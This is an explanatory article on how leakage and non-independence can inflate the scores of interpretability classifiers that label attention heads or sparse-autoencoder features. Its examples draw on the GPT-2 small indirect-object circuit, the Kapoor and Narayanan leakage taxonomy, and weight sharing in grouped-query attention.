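# Leakage and non-independence when interpretability classifiers are tested on held-out attention heads and features

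## What is tested when a classifier of model components is scored on held-out components?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by working out what their internal parts compute. Researchers usually find out what a part does by experiment, for instance by switching it off and recording how the network's output changes. Predicting the result takes less work. A researcher trains a small statistical model on parts whose functions earlier experiments have established, then scores it on parts left out of its training.

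A component is a part of a trained network that a study treats as one item of data. A component classifier predicts a component's label, such as its function, from a description of the component, such as statistics of its weights or activity. The held-out components normally come from the same network as the training components, and many share a layer, a task and a labelling procedure with them. Patterns that hold only under these shared conditions can raise the score, so it may overstate how well the classifier would do on another task or network. Few studies have measured the size of this effect directly.

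### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the current vectors and adding the result to them. The running sum for a token is called its residual stream. Every later layer works from that sum, so all communication between layers goes through it.

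An attention head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs separately. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key weights determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the value and output weights determine what it takes and what it adds at the destination. Researchers often multiply these matrices in pairs to get one query-key (QK) matrix and one output-value (OV) matrix per head.

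After its heads, a layer has a feedforward block whose neurons each compute a single number per token. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes why neurons are hard to study: one neuron often contributes to several unrelated features of the computation. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild a vector x from a few active entries at a time. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a form in which an encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction f·W_dec + b_dec. An SAE feature is one entry of f, together with the direction in W_dec that the entry contributes when it is active. Researchers also train models to explain such features in words, and a test on held-out features is much like a test on held-out heads.

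A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a given task in a network.

### How components get their labels

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

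Wang and colleagues used a refinement of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another input and checks whether the output changes. They replaced what a head sends along chosen paths with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how far the network's preference for the correct name fell. Working backwards from the output, they identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. When they replaced every other head's activation with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the network's preference for the correct name.

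| Class | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
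| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the network's confidence in that name |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are switched off |

A label can record a component's membership in a circuit (this head belongs to the IOI circuit) or its role (this head is a name mover). *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work as searching for the important heads or neurons, then studying what each one does.

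Labels of either sort take a lot of computation to produce. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted how many times an automated search called ACDC had to run GPT-2 small to find a circuit. ACDC tests the connections between components one by one and discards those that barely affect the output. It took 11,918 runs to find the IOI circuit, and between 3,401 and 19,940 across ten behaviours. The search starts from scratch for each new behaviour. Attribution methods estimate the same effects from a few gradient computations, but their scores correlate only weakly with the effects that interventions measure. Statistics of the weights require no model runs, so a classifier that used them and generalised could label the heads of a new model with very little computation.

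Some evidence suggests that weights hold the information such a classifier needs. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents a method that recovers previously identified heads without running the model. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the middle-layer weights of three small character-level models, and in all 15 runs its answer included the head identified by measurement as a copying head. These results show that a head's function can leave traces in its weights. But neither method learns from labelled heads, so the results don't establish whether a classifier trained on some heads would recognise those traces in others.

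Predicted labels also need checking. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) found heads in one mixture-of-experts language model that clustered together well beyond chance (3.05 standard deviations). Switching the cluster off improved the model's predictions, whereas removing a real circuit should make them worse. A classifier saves work only to the extent that researchers can trust its labels without repeating the intervention on every head.

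### Held-out inputs and held-out components

To measure how well a classifier works, a researcher trains it on some of the labelled items (the training set), then tests it on the rest (the test set). In cross-validation, the researcher splits the items into, say, five groups and trains the classifier five times, each time leaving out a different group for testing, so every item is tested once.

A classifier's score on held-out components estimates its accuracy over a target population, meaning all the components that the claim is about. The usual justification assumes that each test item is drawn independently from that population, with no special tie to the training items or the other test items. If that holds and the true accuracy is p, the score on n test items will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). A test item that resembles a training item more than an independent draw would can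 raise the score. Test items that resemble each other make the score less precise than the formula implies. Whether a given resemblance counts as leakage depends on which population the researcher means to make a claim about.

Interpretability researchers already use classifiers widely as probes, and an ordinary probe fits this scheme fairly well. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a typical case. For each head and each of several cognitive functions, such as recalling knowledge, the researchers trained a probe to recognise from the head's output which function a question called for. They trained on 1,124 questions and tested on 285 others. The held-out items were new inputs to the same network, and the claim was about how that network handles such inputs, so anyone who doubted the result could test it on more questions.

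In the dataset for a component classifier, each row is a head, so the sample size is the number of heads. Using more questions would make the description of each head more accurate but would not add rows. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the sample can't be larger than that, and all 144 were trained together in one run.

The held-out items can also be tasks. Khadka trained a circuit-search program on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small and then applied it to seven new behaviours, with the same 144 heads throughout. "Held-out performance" in this field can therefore mean performance on new inputs, tasks, components or networks, and success on one of these does not imply success on the others.

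### A proposed classifier of circuit membership

Mechanistic Validity, a website that collects criteria for judging claims about circuits, proposes a component classifier in *B09 — Weight Classifier*. The classifier is meant to establish whether one can tell from a head's weights alone that it belongs to a circuit.

The procedure first turns each head into a short vector of statistics. These include the effective rank of its QK and OV matrices (roughly, how many independent directions each matrix uses), the norm of the OV matrix (its overall size), the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest (how much one direction dominates), and the head's alignment with a reference head. The labels come from circuits that other researchers found by hand or by methods such as ACDC and edge attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate. A logistic regression, decision tree or small neural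 network then learns to predict from the vector whether the head is in the circuit.

The proposal evaluates the classifier by comparing the heads it selects with those the activation-based method selected. It measures their overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It treats values above 0.7 as strong agreement and values below 0.3 as a sign that the two methods capture different structure. It also treats classifier accuracy above 0.85 as evidence that static weight structure largely determines circuit membership.

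The description of the weight classifier includes no split of the heads into training and test sets, and no result. This matters because a decision tree with no depth limit can label all 144 training heads correctly by memorising them. A companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument*, does list a test on new components, in which a classifier trained on GPT-2 small has to label the heads of Pythia-160M. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* mentions a Jaccard similarity of about zero between weights and activations, while Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit gives an estimate of about 0.61 for a comparison of weight analysis with activation patching. Neither page explains how its figure was obtained. The weight classifier is best treated as a clearly stated design that has not yet been tested.

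### What an accuracy of 0.85 means for the IOI circuit

The threshold of 0.85 is less demanding than it looks because the base rate, the share of heads that belong to the circuit, is low. In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 heads are in the IOI circuit and 118 are not, so a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "not in the circuit" is right 82% of the time. To pass 0.85 on the full list, a classifier needs 123 correct answers, only five more than it would get by always giving that answer.

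The margin is even smaller on a test set. Holding out 20% of the heads gives 29 test heads, of which about five belong to the circuit. Labelling every head as outside the circuit then scores 24 out of 29, or 83%. A classifier that finds only one of the five circuit heads, with no false positives, scores 25 out of 29, or 86%, and passes. Its Jaccard similarity with the true set is only 0.2. By the proposal's scales, this result would count as evidence both that weights largely determine membership and that weights and activations capture different structure.

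Always answering "not in the circuit" can also pass the 0.85 threshold by chance. If the researcher draws the 29 test heads at random, about 36% of draws contain four or fewer circuit heads, and the constant answer then scores at least 86%. A stratified split prevents this by fixing the share of circuit heads in the test set, but the test set is still small. With 29 independent test heads and a true accuracy of 0.82, the formula above gives a typical error of seven percentage points, more than twice the distance from 0.82 to 0.85. The problem is worse when classifying heads by role, because a class of two heads, such as the previous token heads, has no member in the test set in about 64% of random draws.

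The base rate also depends on the unit and on the labeller. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit over pairs of a head and a token position, and it includes 1.1% of the pairs but 18% of the heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed some of the head scores, replaced one of the duplicate token heads with a different head, and labelled more previous token and induction heads. Base rates for other labels can be quite different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 35–63% of heads attend mainly to the first position of the text, so a classifier that always gave the same answer for that label would score between 50% and 65%.

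Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page recommends reporting the base rate, which would expose most of these problems. Another remedy is to report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random circuit head above a random non-circuit head. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the base rate. But with five circuit heads and 24 others, the AUC is an average over 120 pairs, and each circuit head is in 24 of them. A single circuit head that falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom therefore lowers the AUC by 0.2. Five-fold cross-validation tests all 26 circuit heads and reduces that drop to about 0.04. It also uses every head in GPT-2 small, so a larger sample has to come from other tasks or other networks.

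## When does dependence between training and test components count as leakage?

Adding heads from other tasks or networks would enlarge the sample, but it would also change which resemblances between training and test heads matter. A resemblance that raises the score without supporting the claim is a form of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not exist in the population the claim is about, so it usually inflates the score. The definition is meant for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, including those that use a component classifier's accuracy as evidence that weights reveal function.

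Kapoor and Narayanan have also counted published papers affected by leakage. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reports 329 papers in 17 fields, based on 20 earlier reviews. The 2023 journal version reports 294 papers in 17 fields, based on 22 reviews. The running list on the Princeton University website of the same name, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. The total probably fell from 329 to 294 because two reviews were recounted. The preprint counts all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review as affected, while the website counts 16 and 22.

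These totals are lower bounds because most of the reviewers read papers without checking the code. They also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a representative sample of research. For example, one review of legal studies accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. None of the 41 reviews on the website covers interpretability, but 11 report non-independence between training and test data, the type of leakage closest to the problem with heads.

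### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three groups. In the first (L1), the researcher fails to keep the test data separate from the training data. In the second (L2), the model receives an input it should not have. In the third (L3), the test set does not represent the population the claim is about. The table lists all eight types, each with an invented example. "Feature" in the type names means any input to a model, not an SAE feature.

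| Type | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | The researcher scores the model on its training data | Reporting a decision tree's accuracy on the same 144 heads that trained it |
| L1.2 Joint pre-processing | The researcher prepares training and test data together | Scaling each weight statistic by its mean and spread over all heads before splitting them |
| L1.3 Joint feature selection | Test data influence the choice of inputs | Keeping the ten weight statistics that best separate circuit heads from the others across all heads |
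| L1.4 Duplicates | The same item is in both sets | Pooling two SAE dictionaries that contain the same feature |
| L2 Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome | Predicting the label "induction head" from the attention score that defines it |
| L3.1 Temporal leakage | A model that should forecast has seen later data | Forecasting which heads will become induction heads with a classifier trained on later stages of the same network's training |
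| L3.2 Non-independence | Training and test items come from the same units | Splitting one network's heads at random, then claiming to label the heads of new networks |
| L3.3 Sampling bias | The test set misrepresents the population | Testing only on heads whose role is clear-cut |

The harm from joint pre-processing varies widely. Scaling passes on only the mean and spread of each statistic, and no labels. Balancing the classes before the split can be much worse. Suppose a researcher enters each of the 26 IOI circuit heads five times, to roughly match the 118 other heads, and then holds out 20% of the rows at random. More than 99% of the circuit heads in the test set will have an exact copy in the training set. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning, cites 21 papers on predicting preterm birth with the same mistake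 of oversampling before splitting.

Target encoding, one of the mechanisms studied in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), replaces a category with a statistic of the outcome in that category. A researcher might replace a head's layer number with the share of that layer's heads that belong to the circuit. If the calculation includes the test heads, a share of zero reveals the labels of all twelve heads in the layer.

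Feature selection is risky for heads because there are so few of them. Given 144 heads and several hundred candidate statistics, some statistics will separate the circuit heads from the others by chance. A researcher who selects on all the labels will favour statistics that also happen to separate the test heads. The choice of reference head carries a similar risk in Mechanistic Validity's proposed classifier, which uses each head's alignment with that reference. If the reference is a known circuit head and ends up in the test set, its perfect alignment with itself may reveal its label.

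Illegitimate features can arise by accident when a researcher computes the labels and the inputs from the same measurements. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a head's role depends on statistics such as its induction score, the average attention it pays to the previous occurrence of the current token. A classifier given this score would only have to learn the rule that turns scores into labels. Entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, reveals less about the role. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first of 100 positions has an entropy of at most 1.1 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a head that attends to all positions equally. Low entropy therefore strongly suggests that a head concentrates on some position, but does not show which one.

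Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate illegitimate features with a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient took drugs for it. A model would not have this information for a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. The induction score is similar because a researcher must run the network to obtain it, and can then assign the label without a classifier.

The taxonomy doesn't cover one kind of leakage. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for a software tool, describes how information passes from a test set to a researcher who repeatedly uses its scores to choose the next model. Small test sets make this worse. Suppose a researcher tries 20 classifiers on 29 test heads, and each has a true accuracy of 82%, no better than always answering "not in the circuit". If the classifiers' errors were independent, the best score would be about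 94% on average. Real variants of a classifier make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. But once the researcher has used all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, there are no new ones to test on.

### One random split and four claims

Kapoor and Narayanan count non-independence between training and test items as leakage, unless the population the claim is about has "the same dependence structure". The dependence structure is the pattern of ties between items, such as which heads share a layer or a network. Dependence between training and test components is therefore not leakage if the components the classifier will be used on are tied to the training components in the same way as the test components are.

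Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, consider a model that diagnoses disease from eye scans, with two eyes per patient. If the researcher splits the scans by eye, many test eyes will come from patients whose other eye is in the training set. This is leakage if the model is meant for new patients, who have no scans in the training set. The same split is reasonable if the model will assess a patient's second eye after doctors have examined the first.

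In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited 128 datasets from a time-series archive and found 41 whose test set was not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, the two sets shared identical series. In the other 24, the split did not suit the task. Whether the same people may appear in both sets, for example, depends on what the dataset is meant to test. One dataset should test whether a model can recognise grasps by people it has not seen, yet all five people are in both sets. Another should test whether a model can recognise a known person in a new recording, so people should appear in both sets, but the two sets also come from the same recording sessions.

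The same reasoning applies to heads. Suppose a researcher has labels for 100 randomly chosen heads of GPT-2 small, trains a classifier on 80 of them and tests it on the other 20. On average, the training set will include about six of the eleven other heads in a test head's layer. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher claims.

The first claim is that the classifier can label the remaining 44 heads of GPT-2 small. These heads are related to the training heads in the same way as the test heads are. If the researcher retrains on all 100 labelled heads, an unlabelled head will have about eight training heads in its layer, slightly more than a test head had. The random split is therefore a fair test of this claim, even though the training and test heads are far from independent. But this holds only because the researcher chose the labelled heads at random. If they were the heads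 with the most striking behaviour, the remaining heads would differ from them systematically, and the score would have sampling bias.

The claim is also of limited use for a label like IOI circuit membership, because Wang and colleagues searched the whole network and left no heads to label. It makes more sense for SAE features, because a dictionary can contain many thousands of them and a researcher may want to label the unexamined ones automatically.

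The random split is leaky for a claim about heads in other layers, so that claim needs different evidence. Each test head had about six training heads in its layer, whereas a head in an unlabeled layer has none. If the classifier has learned what circuit heads look like in a particular layer, this will help it on the test heads but may be useless in the new layer.

The split is also leaky for a claim about other tasks, because the training and test labels come from the same task. Pooling labels from several tasks, with one row for each pair of a head and a task, and splitting the rows at random doesn't fix this, because every task will probably be in both sets. The researcher has to hold out whole tasks. The same heads can be in both sets, since a new task in GPT-2 small will use the same 144 heads. Khadka's test on seven new behaviours had this form. The classifier also needs some description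 of the task as an input, or it will select the same heads for every task.

The gap is widest when the claim is about other networks, because the test heads come from the same training run as the training heads and a new network's heads would not. Pooling heads from several networks does not help if the researcher splits the pool at random, because heads from each network will be in both sets. Holding out whole networks helps, but the number of networks then limits the evidence. Baygin and colleagues make the equivalent point about hospitals, where ten thousand images from three centres provide only three tests of whether a model works at a new centre.

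A split can be leaky for a claim even if the claim is true and the score is not too high. A classifier might have learned a rule that holds in every transformer, and it would then do just as well on a new network. But a classifier that had learned only the peculiarities of GPT-2 small could get the same score on the random split, and repeating the split with different random draws would not tell the two apart. As Baygin and colleagues point out, repeated splits can give very similar scores and still estimate performance on the wrong task.

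### Information available at prediction time

An older definition leads to similar conclusions by different reasoning. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the model. Under this definition, what is legitimate depends on the goal of the modelling, and leakage can involve data that are not independent. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026), the 2012 paper divides leakage into illegitimate features and illegitimate training examples.

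One test for heads is whether the labels of other heads in the same layer will be available when the classifier makes its predictions. They will be if the researcher is filling in missing labels in a partly labelled network, but not if the researcher is moving on to an unlabelled layer or a new network. This test gives the same answers as Kapoor and Narayanan's clause about dependence, and may be easier to apply because a researcher can list what will be known at the time of prediction without describing every dependence between heads.

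An input can satisfy one definition and not the other. A head's layer number is always available, so it passes a simple availability test. Kapoor and Narayanan also require the researcher to argue that a claim made using each input is of scientific interest. If the claim is that a head's function can be inferred from its weights, a classifier that relies on layer numbers does not support it, however accurate the classifier is. The layer number is legitimate if the aim is only to label heads as accurately as possible.

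They also differ over sampling bias. If a researcher leaves heads with an ambiguous role out of the dataset, no forbidden information reaches the classifier, but the test becomes easier than the real task. Kapoor and Narayanan give a parallel from autism research, where excluding borderline cases probably made a model look better than it was. They acknowledge that earlier work did not treat sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it has the same cause, a spurious correlation between inputs and outcome, and the same effect on the score. Their broader definition is useful for component classifiers because the heads with published labels are often the ones that were easiest to interpret.

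The REFORMS checklist, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on, covers the same ground in a different arrangement. Three of its 32 items concern leakage:

- Item 6a asks for a justification that pre-processing and modelling use only the training data.
- Item 6b asks how the researcher dealt with duplicates and dependencies between the training and test sets.
- Item 6c asks for a justification that each input is legitimate.

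Data quality (item 3g) covers whether the data represent the target population, and generalisability (item 8a) covers evidence that the findings hold elsewhere.

A researcher testing a component classifier has to identify the population that the claim is about (item 1a) before answering item 6b. The example in item 6b is to keep all samples from one patient in the same set. Someone who treated each head as a patient would keep all of a head's rows together. That would be a mistake if the claim were about new tasks in the same network, because it would test the classifier on new heads and old tasks. The guidance on sample size is to distinguish the number of individuals from the number of rows. A dataset of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 19 tasks has 2,736 rows, but only 19 tasks and one network.

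### Leakage and poor generalisation

A classifier can also fail on a new population even when its original evaluation was sound. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lack of generalisation, as distinct from leakage. Leakage concerns a mismatch between the test set and the population the claim is about, whereas a lack of generalisation appears when someone applies a result about one population to another. DataEval adds that a difficult task or a shortage of training data is not leakage either, since both can lower performance without information reaching the model improperly.

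Whether a drop in score on new components reveals leakage can depend on what the researcher claimed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a classifier scores 0.9 on a random split of GPT-2 small's heads and 0.6 on the heads of another network. The lower score reveals leakage if the researcher used the 0.9 to claim that the classifier works on transformers in general, but only a lack of generalisation if the claim was limited to GPT-2 small.

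A researcher can therefore remove the leakage by narrowing the claim. This is legitimate, but the narrower claim no longer covers new networks, where a classifier would save the most work. The distinction is also hard to apply when a paper doesn't state its target population, which Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues say is common.

Even when a claim is stated clearly, it is not always possible to tell which problem has occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of sampling bias include models that detect pneumonia in images from one hospital but fail on images from another. Many researchers would call this a change in the data between hospitals, and Baygin and colleagues note that differences between medical centres can involve both clustering and a genuine shift. For attention heads, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 could likewise mean that shared conditions inflated the first score, or that circuit heads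 really differ in the second network.

A researcher could try to separate these explanations by retraining GPT-2 small from a different random starting point, labelling the new heads by the same procedure, and testing the classifier on them. The architecture, training data and task would be unchanged. If the score fell as much as it did on the other network, the classifier would more likely have relied on details of the original training run. If the score stayed near 0.9, the failure on the other network would more likely come from differences in design or training data.

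## How do shared layers and shared weights make attention heads alike?

Attention heads in one network resemble each other for several reasons besides their shared training run. Heads in the same layer have the same depth and input, and in many recent models some of them also share key and value weights. Heads in different layers are also related, because later heads read the output of earlier ones.

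### Depth as a shortcut

All the heads in a layer get their information from the same residual stream. Depth also affects what a head can usefully do. An induction head, for example, usually relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer. In the list of 36 labelled GPT-2 small heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues used, all ten previous token heads are in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0), all six induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, and all 13 name movers, including the negative and backup ones, are in layers 9 to 11.

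The weights change with depth as well. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrix is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, while the norm of the OV matrix gradually rises. In the middle layers, the singular values of the QK matrices are more even than in the early layers, and those of the OV matrices are more even than in the late layers. Mechanistic Validity proposes a classifier that takes the OV norm, the effective ranks and a ratio of singular values as inputs, so all its main inputs carry information about the layer. The classifier could learn that a large OV norm means a late layer and that a late layer means a name mover, without learning anything about how heads copy names.

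The list of 36 heads allows a rough estimate of how accurate this shortcut could be. Of the 101 pairs of heads with the same role, 26 (26%) are in the same layer, compared with 8% of all pairs of heads in the network. A rule that gives each labelled head the most common role among the other labelled heads in its layer would be right for about 22 of the 36 heads (61%), whereas always answering "previous token head" would be right for ten. The rule uses no weights, so a classifier that scored 60% on these roles might have learned only which roles are common in each layer.

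Depth is less useful for predicting whether a head is on the list at all. Layer 10 has six labelled heads and layer 1 has none, but no layer has a majority of labelled heads. A rule based only on the layer therefore could not be more accurate than always answering "not labelled", although it might still rank heads better than chance and so raise the AUC.

Statistics meant to identify specialised heads can instead reflect how deep a head is in the model. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied three language models with about a billion active parameters each, and scored every head by how many independent directions its output used over the course of training. The highest-scoring heads were mostly general-purpose ones in layers 0 and 1, so Xu needed further tests to find the heads that mattered for a particular task.

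Larger models show a similar pattern. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* tested six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, for heads that perform any of 20 operations, such as going from a country to its capital, and found most of these heads in the middle and upper layers. Its method, MAPS, combines a head's value and output weights with the model's vocabulary to work out which tokens the head promotes when it reads a given token. A head counted as performing an operation if the right token was among its top candidates for at least 15% of the word pairs.

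In a second test, the language model GPT-4o looked for patterns in the strongest mappings of 2,224 heads from GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. It found a pattern for 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. Part of this difference may come from the method, because MAPS can only describe operations on pairs of vocabulary tokens, and early layers may perform other kinds of operations. A classifier trained on such labels could score well by learning the depths at which the labelling method works.

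### How alike are heads in the same layer?

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the attention patterns of the 144 heads in BERT, an early transformer, and found that heads in the same layer often behaved similarly. Heads in early layers tended to attend to a marker at the start of the text, those in middle layers to a marker that separates passages, and those in deep layers to full stops and commas. Other patterns were less tied to depth. For example, the four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token were in four different layers.

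Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for resemblance between heads by comparing their weights. Each weight matrix of a head in GPT-2 small reads from, or writes to, a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The projection kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap by summing cos²θᵢ over the 64 principal angles between them, θ₁ to θ₆₄. The sum is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random subspaces it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

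They compared the same type of weight in two heads, such as query weights with query weights. The overlap averaged 7.65 over all pairs of heads, and in most cases the average was higher for pairs in the same layer. The deeper the layer, the more its heads overlapped in query weights and in key weights, and the less they overlapped in value weights and in output weights.

How alike heads in the same layer appear depends on the measure. The composition score, an older measure from Elhage and colleagues, gives more weight to the directions that a head uses most strongly. By that measure, heads in the same layer were only about as similar as heads in general. A researcher testing a classifier therefore needs to know how alike these heads are on the classifier's own inputs. If those inputs are norms or ranks, a study of subspaces cannot show this. The researcher would need the share of each input's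 variation that lies between layers (its intraclass correlation), which Yamagiwa and colleagues did not report.

They tested whether heads with the same role have similar weights by ranking pairs of heads by overlap. The AUC for picking out same-role pairs averaged 0.81. It was 0.998 for the key weights of induction heads but 0.36, worse than chance, for the key weights of duplicate token heads. The average may partly reflect shared layers rather than shared roles, since heads with the same role are often in the same layer. Comparing only heads within a layer would separate the two, but the ranking mixed pairs from the same layer and different layers.

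There is also good evidence that heads in the same layer can do quite different things. Among the 36 labelled heads, 52 pairs share a layer, and only half of those share a role. Layer 10 contains a name mover, four backup name movers, and a negative name mover that works against them.

Interventions also suggest that heads in the same layer are not interchangeable. Xu compared the effect of switching off selected heads with that of switching off equally many random heads in the same layers, using ten random draws. In Pythia 1B, switching off five selected heads cut accuracy by 69 percentage points on a task of completing a range of years, while switching off random heads had no effect. On the IOI task in OLMoE 1B-7B, the drop was 18 points for the selected heads and 0.5 points for random ones.

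The contrast between selected and random heads was weaker in the earliest layers. On a task that involves continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing five selected heads from OLMo 1B cut accuracy by 81 points, and removing random heads from the same layers cut it by 58 points on average. The selected heads were concentrated in the first layers, which process the input tokens, so disrupting those layers probably caused much of the damage, regardless of which heads were removed.

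Heads with the same role can also appear at many depths. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads in all layers of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, but depth affected how they worked. Heads in early layers often copied literally, looking for an earlier occurrence of the same token, while heads in the middle layers could match words that rhymed or had the same meaning in another language.

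Some heads have more than one role. One early head that Luger and colleagues examined did three unrelated things: it connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connected the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to the previous one. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* reports that between 11% and 38% of the heads it classified, depending on the model, performed operations from more than one category, such as factual knowledge and translation. A dataset with one label per head hides this variety and can make heads in a layer look more alike than they are.

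### Query heads that share key and value weights

GPT-2 small gives each head its own query, key, value and output weights. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of key and value weights. Each query head still has its own query and output weights, so researchers usually count it as a separate head.

Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, one of the models that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied, has 24 layers with 14 query heads each, or 336 in total. Each layer has only two sets of key and value weights, so seven query heads share each of the model's 48 sets. If a researcher holds out 20% of the query heads at random, an average of 4.8 of the six other heads that share a test head's key and value weights will be in the training set. Only about one test head in 20,000 will have none there, so a random split puts practically every test head's key and value matrices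 in the training set too.

How much this sharing helps a classifier depends on its inputs. Any statistic of the key or value weights alone is identical for all seven heads in a group. Statistics of the QK and OV matrices can differ between heads because each head has its own query and output weights, but the shared key or value weights limit how much these matrices can differ. For example, all seven QK matrices can depend only on the information that the shared key weights extract from the source token.

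Heads in a group also tend to have similar functions. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* found that in the two Llama-3.1 models, which use grouped-query attention, heads in the same group often performed the same operations or suppressed outputs that other heads in the group promoted. The paper does not report how often this happened or compare it with the similarity of heads from different groups in the same layer.

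The labels that Yamagiwa and colleagues used for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct include 19 pairs of heads with the same role and layer. If consecutive heads form a group, as is usual, 14 of these pairs share key and value weights, compared with about nine if roles were shuffled at random within each layer. Induction heads account for most of the excess. All ten of their pairs share weights, compared with only two of the six pairs of name movers. This suggests that sharing weights makes some heads more alike than sharing a layer does, though 19 overlapping pairs from one model are weak evidence.

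Shared weights can also produce a misleadingly high score. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well a similarity measure called linear CKA ranked pairs of heads with the same role above other pairs. Their score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of selected pairs that are correct) against recall (the share of correct pairs that are selected). For the key weights of induction heads, the area was 0.002 in GPT-2 small and 0.000 in BLOOM-560M, neither of which shares weights between heads. It was 0.141 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where groups of heads share key weights.

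Almost all of that increase can come from the shared weights. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 1,008 pairs of heads with identical key weights, which all tie for first in the ranking. They include ten of the 36 pairs of induction heads, so selecting the tied pairs gives a recall of 28% but a precision of only 1%. On a precision-recall plot, the area under a straight line from 100% precision at zero recall to this point is 0.14. The score is therefore little evidence of whether linear CKA can recognise induction heads that do not share weights.

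### Heads that read what other heads wrote

Heads in different layers can also have related weights. When an earlier head writes to the same directions of the residual stream that a later head reads from, the earlier head's output weights overlap with the later head's query, key or value weights. Elhage and colleagues designed the composition score to detect such links, and Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether the projection kernel detects them better.

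They measured how strongly the earlier head's output weights matched the later head's query, key and value weights in all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. They kept the 20 strongest pairs for each of the three weight types, 60 in total, and counted how many of the heads in these pairs were among the 36 labelled ones.

| | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
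| Labelled heads in the strongest pairs | 22 | 14 |
| Other heads in the strongest pairs | 30 | 32 |
| Pairs in which both heads are labelled | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

Among 60 random pairs, about four would have both heads labelled. By this measure, the composition score was therefore no better than chance, while the projection kernel found more than four times as many such pairs as expected by chance. The difference remained when more pairs were kept per route. With 10 pairs per route, both heads were labelled in 33% of pairs for the projection kernel and 10% for the composition score. With 30 pairs per route, the figures were 24% and 11%.

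The composition score also changes when the weights are rewritten in a standard way that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. After this rewriting, its count fell from three pairs to none, while the projection kernel's count fell only from 18 to 17. The projection kernel is therefore better evidence that labelled heads are aligned. The alignment is incomplete, though, because some links in the IOI circuit, such as those from the duplicate token heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, showed little overlap.

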